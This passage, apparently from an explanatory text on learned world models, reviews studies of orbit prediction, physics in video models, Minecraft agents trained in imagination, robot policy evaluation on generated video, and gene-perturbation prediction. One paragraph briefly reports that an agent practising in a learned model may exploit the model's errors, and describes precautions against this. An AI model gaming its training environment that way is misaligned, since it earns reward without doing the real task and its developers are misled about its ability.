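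A learned model can do worse than this, because the error it adds at each step may itself grow. The simulation lemma assumes a limit on the error in every state, but a network's accuracy usually depends on how closely its input resembles its training data. When the network takes its own slightly wrong predictions as input, they may resemble nothing in that data.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows how small prediction errors can grow when a network simulates a planet's orbit. The network was given 50 points on an orbit and predicted the next 50, with each prediction fed back in as input. Its small initial errors grew so quickly that the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions in the training inputs, while still requiring the correct next position, taught the network to recover from small errors.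 A moderate amount of noise gave the best orbits, because too much obscured the information in the positions.

### Do video models learn the laws of motion?

A model that had learned a general law could predict what happens in situations far from its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this with simple simulated videos, such as a ball moving at constant speed. They trained networks from scratch, so that nothing learned elsewhere could affect the result, on up to 3 million videos. Given the first three frames of a new video, enough to work out the ball's speed, each network generated the rest.

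Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, the largest network's average error in the ball's speed was 0.012 in the simulator's units. The method of measuring speed from video accounts for about 0.010 of that. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. Larger networks and more videos made predictions within the range more accurate but didn't reliably improve predictions outside it.

The network's errors tended to resemble its training examples. When Kang and colleagues trained a network only on slow and fast balls and then showed it one at medium speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down to match one of the two groups. The problem mostly disappeared when they narrowed the gap between the groups. In another test, they trained a network on fast balls moving in both directions. When they showed it a slow ball moving right, it sometimes generated a ball that suddenly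 reversed direction, probably because the closest training examples included a fast ball moving left.

Another network learned from videos of red balls and blue squares. Given a red square, it turned the square into a ball, and given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square. It did this in all 1,400 tests, even though no object in the training videos changed shape. Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks copied the nearest training example, matching colour first, then size, speed and shape.

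The network did better with new combinations of familiar objects. In a more complicated simulator, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. Kang and colleagues kept ten of these for testing. People judged 67% of the generated test videos physically wrong when the network had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30 and 10% when it had trained on 60. The training sets with more combinations also contained more videos, which may explain part of the improvement.

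Some errors came from the images' limited resolution. When a ball was within a pixel of fitting through a gap, the image didn't show whether it would pass, so even a network with perfect knowledge of mechanics could not have predicted the outcome.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A model can also predict very accurately without having found the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on planetary orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. For solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

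Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law of gravity, and three left out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law when applied to a predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the failure.

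In a similar test on the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves and then had it reconstruct the board. The reconstruction often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real board. This suggests that such networks keep the distinctions their original task requires and lose others.

This matters more to an agent than to a spectator. An astronomer can predict the path of an undisturbed planet by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and continuing the curve. But when an agent fires a spacecraft's engine, the spacecraft leaves its old ellipse, and the agent has to combine the engine's thrust with gravity to predict the new path.

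Liu and colleagues traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval a separate code, so the network initially represented neighbouring positions as no more related than distant ones. After training, its representations still preserved the layout of space only roughly. Without accurate distances, the network was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

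With ordinary numbers for the coordinates and noise added during training, the network predicted orbits accurately but still did not learn a force law. What it learned depended on how much of the past it could use. Liu and colleagues tried to estimate two kinds of quantity from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. The table shows R², which is 1 for a perfect estimate.

| Positions the network can use | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
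|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history, the network behaved like Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and with a short one more like Newton. The second result is less surprising than it sounds. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ current + (current − previous) + acceleration × Δt²

The two positions supply everything except the acceleration, so a network that predicts accurately from them has to compute something very close to the force. Liu and colleagues knew two positions were enough because they already knew Newton's laws. The inequality in the robot's case accounts for this help, since their choice to use two positions is one of the assumptions in D.

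The network with the longer history also predicted future positions more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks need the force law to handle truly unfamiliar situations, but they did not test their own networks in such situations.

### Larger video models in 2026

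Recent experiments with much larger models had more favourable results than Kang and colleagues' did. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six large video models on 5,206 videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training objective was only to reproduce the videos and included no law of physics.

A pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, and a 60° swing takes 7.1% longer than a 10° swing. The training videos contained almost no evidence of this, because the terms that produce the difference made up only 0.74% of the lamp's squared displacement. Five of the six models still reproduced the effect when given two seconds of a swing to continue. The most accurate model, Wan, also responded correctly in 60 of 63 tests where the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the earthquake halfway through.

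These models did more than copy the nearest swing in their training videos. They had already been trained on large general collections of video, which may explain why they did better than networks trained from scratch on coloured shapes. But the earlier training was not enough by itself. Before training on the lamp videos, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests.

A model could also learn the law but fail to apply it. Given a single picture of a lamp released at 60°, one model left it hanging motionless. Given two seconds of real motion ending in the same position, it made the lamp swing with the correct dependence on width. Only Wan could usually start the motion from one picture. Li and colleagues conclude that knowing a law, working out the current state and predicting what follows from it are separate abilities. When they extended the tests to a rocking block,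 the models were worse at brief impacts than at continuous motion.

Models without such specialised training remain unreliable across physics. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video models on 40 tasks in areas such as optics, fluids, magnetism and melting, using direct measurements of the generated videos. For example, a ball thrown at 45° should rise to a quarter of the distance it travels, whatever its speed or apparent size. The best model scored 57.76 out of 100.

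Consistency from frame to frame contributes 15% of that score and the physical measurements contribute 85%, but the measurements count as zero if an object flickers or changes identity too much. A model therefore loses points for videos that are impossible to measure as well as for wrong physics, so the score is not the percentage of laws the model obeyed. Both faults are serious for an agent that plans with the video.

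### Learning Minecraft from recordings

An imperfect model can still be good enough to practise in. In the video game *Minecraft*, an experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported the first agent to find one without human examples or a designed series of lessons. The agent learned a world model while playing, but needed 100 million steps in the game.

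*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent, Dreamer 4, that never played Minecraft during training. It learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, then practised inside that model. In 1,000 hour-long test games, each in a new random world, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. An agent trained to copy the players, starting from a model already trained on images and text, made the pickaxe in 11% of games.

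Hafner and colleagues also tested how many of the recorded actions a world model needs. They trained one on all the video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours, about 4% of the total. By two measures of image accuracy, the model achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having all the actions. The test measured how well the model predicted video, so it doesn't show that an agent could find diamonds with so few recorded actions.

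Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from three regions of *Minecraft*, the ordinary Overworld and the stranger Nether and End, but supplied actions only for the Overworld. In the other two regions it still achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement, so it had combined what it learned about actions with what it learned about those places from video. When they also left out the Nether videos, the model predicted that region poorly.

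An agent that practises in a learned model may exploit the model's errors, and Hafner and colleagues took several precautions against this. They started every imagined sequence from a recorded moment and penalised the policy for departing too far from what the recorded players did. They trained the model's predictions on an even sample of the recordings, because a model trained mainly on clips of successful play would tend to predict success whatever the agent did. They also kept the agent's current task out of the model's predictions, so that the model would not predict a diamond just because the agent's task was to get one.

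The model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds. If the agent turns away from a wall for longer than that and then looks back, the model has to generate the view without any memory of the wall. When a person played inside the model, they could complete 14 of 16 tasks, including building a wall and riding a boat, though items in their inventory sometimes changed. In the best rival model, they could complete five, and the model often filled in large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks.

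### Testing robots and cars on generated video

Engineers can also use generated video to compare robots' policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) trained Google's video model Veo 2 further on recordings of a two-armed robot. Given a set of planned movements, the model generates video of what the robot's four cameras would show. People then watched the videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

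The team compared these results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. In familiar surroundings, the simulator ranked eight policies accurately, and real success rates rose almost linearly with the predicted ones. But the predicted rates were too low, so an engineer could use the simulator to choose the best policy but not to estimate how often it would succeed.

Choromanski and colleagues also edited the scenes to include things missing from the robot's training, such as a stuffed octopus or a red tablecloth. They then built the same scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an extra toy on the table would lower the success rate least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though this comes from only a few conditions.

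The same method also revealed dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The team then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. Nobody had recorded this robot doing these things, but the general video model had been trained on other video of laptops, scissors and hands, and the robot's policy supplied the movements.

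The tests lasted only eight seconds each. Small objects that touch each other remained difficult to simulate, and new objects sometimes appeared spontaneously while the gripper was handling something else. An engineer therefore has to repeat any important finding with a real robot, which is possible when the test involves scissors and a laptop but much harder when it involves a serious accident.

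Self-driving car companies face this problem with rare events on the road. In February 2026, Waymo described a simulator based on Google DeepMind's world model Genie 3. It generates camera images and laser measurements for situations such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The model can learn what an elephant looks like from general video, and engineers can check whether the generated images match the laser distances. But if none of their cars has encountered an elephant, they can't compare the simulation with their own recordings of one.

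Generated events don't show how often the real ones happen. Suppose a fallen tree blocks one real trip in 100,000, and engineers put one in every hundredth simulated trip so that the car gets enough practice. To estimate the car's average performance on the road, they have to give each of those trips about a thousandth of its normal weight. That correction depends on the real rate, which has to come from observation. If 300,000 recorded trips contain no fallen tree, the engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 100,000, and generating another million trips would not lower that limit.

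### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Nobody can write down all the rules of a cell, so a cell simulator has to be learned from experiments. One goal is to predict how the activity of thousands of genes will change when scientists turn one or two genes up or down. There are about 200 million possible pairs of human genes, far too many to test.

In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep learning models with much simpler methods. Five of the models had first learned from large collections of single-cell measurements. One test used data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs.

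The simple method adds the effects of the two single changes on a logarithmic scale. If one change doubles the activity of a third gene and the other quadruples it, the method predicts that both together will multiply it by eight. The method assumes that the two changes do not interact, yet all seven models had larger errors than it did. The results give no evidence that any of the models had learned how paired changes interact, which is the main reason for wanting such a model.

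None of the models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the effects in the training data, at predicting the effects of changing a single gene that had not been changed in training. Giving the linear model information from large collections of undisturbed cells improved its predictions only slightly, but information from other experiments that changed genes improved them more. This suggests a way forward, and it fits the difference between what can be learned by watching and by acting.

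In a preprint later that year, Henry Miller and colleagues replied that common measures of error overrate methods that always predict the average response. Most genes hardly respond to a given change, so such a method is nearly right about most of them and wrong about the few that matter. On measures designed to avoid this problem, they found that deep learning models did beat uninformative predictions. This is a good objection to comparisons with the average, but a weaker one to comparisons with the sum of two effects, because that sum depends on which genes were changed. Researchers still have to show that the models can predict interactions.

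### Knowing when a model has left its data

A model would be safer to use if it could indicate which of its predictions were guesses. A common method is to train several networks on the same recordings, starting from different random weights, and compare their predictions. These should agree where the recordings determine the answer, but may differ elsewhere.

Suppose five networks predict that the inspection robot will take between 3.9 and 4.1 minutes to travel along a familiar corridor. For a ramp that appears in no recording, their predictions range from 2 to 11 minutes. Because this range is so wide, the robot can subtract a penalty from the score of any plan that uses the ramp. In 2020 Tianhe Yu and colleagues developed an agent that applies this kind of penalty. Rahul Kidambi and colleagues proposed ending an imagined sequence with a low reward as soon as the networks' predictions differ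 too much. Both methods did well in standard tests with simulated robots that learned from fixed records.

Disagreement between networks also helps an agent distinguish ignorance from chance. If a fair coin determines whether a lamp is on, every well-trained network will give a probability of 0.5 that it is on. The networks agree because more data would not improve the prediction. If one network gives 0.1 and another gives 0.9, more observations would probably help, so an agent can use disagreement to choose where to explore.

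But networks that share the same data and design can share the same mistake. If none of the recordings contains a glass door, all five networks may predict that the robot will pass through one, and the range of their answers will be narrow. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several ways of estimating uncertainty on data increasingly different from the training data. Groups of networks usually did best, but every method's estimates became less reliable as the difference grew.

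Another approach is to compute an observation's probability under the model and treat improbable observations as unfamiliar, but this can fail badly. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to the kind of picture they had been trained on. One reason is that the house number images were smoother and more uniform, which made them easier to predict pixel by pixel.

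The robot can also compare each prediction with what happens next. If all five networks predict that it will move half a metre and it doesn't move, they are wrong about something. This comparison catches mistakes that disagreement between the networks misses, but only after the robot has reached the glass.
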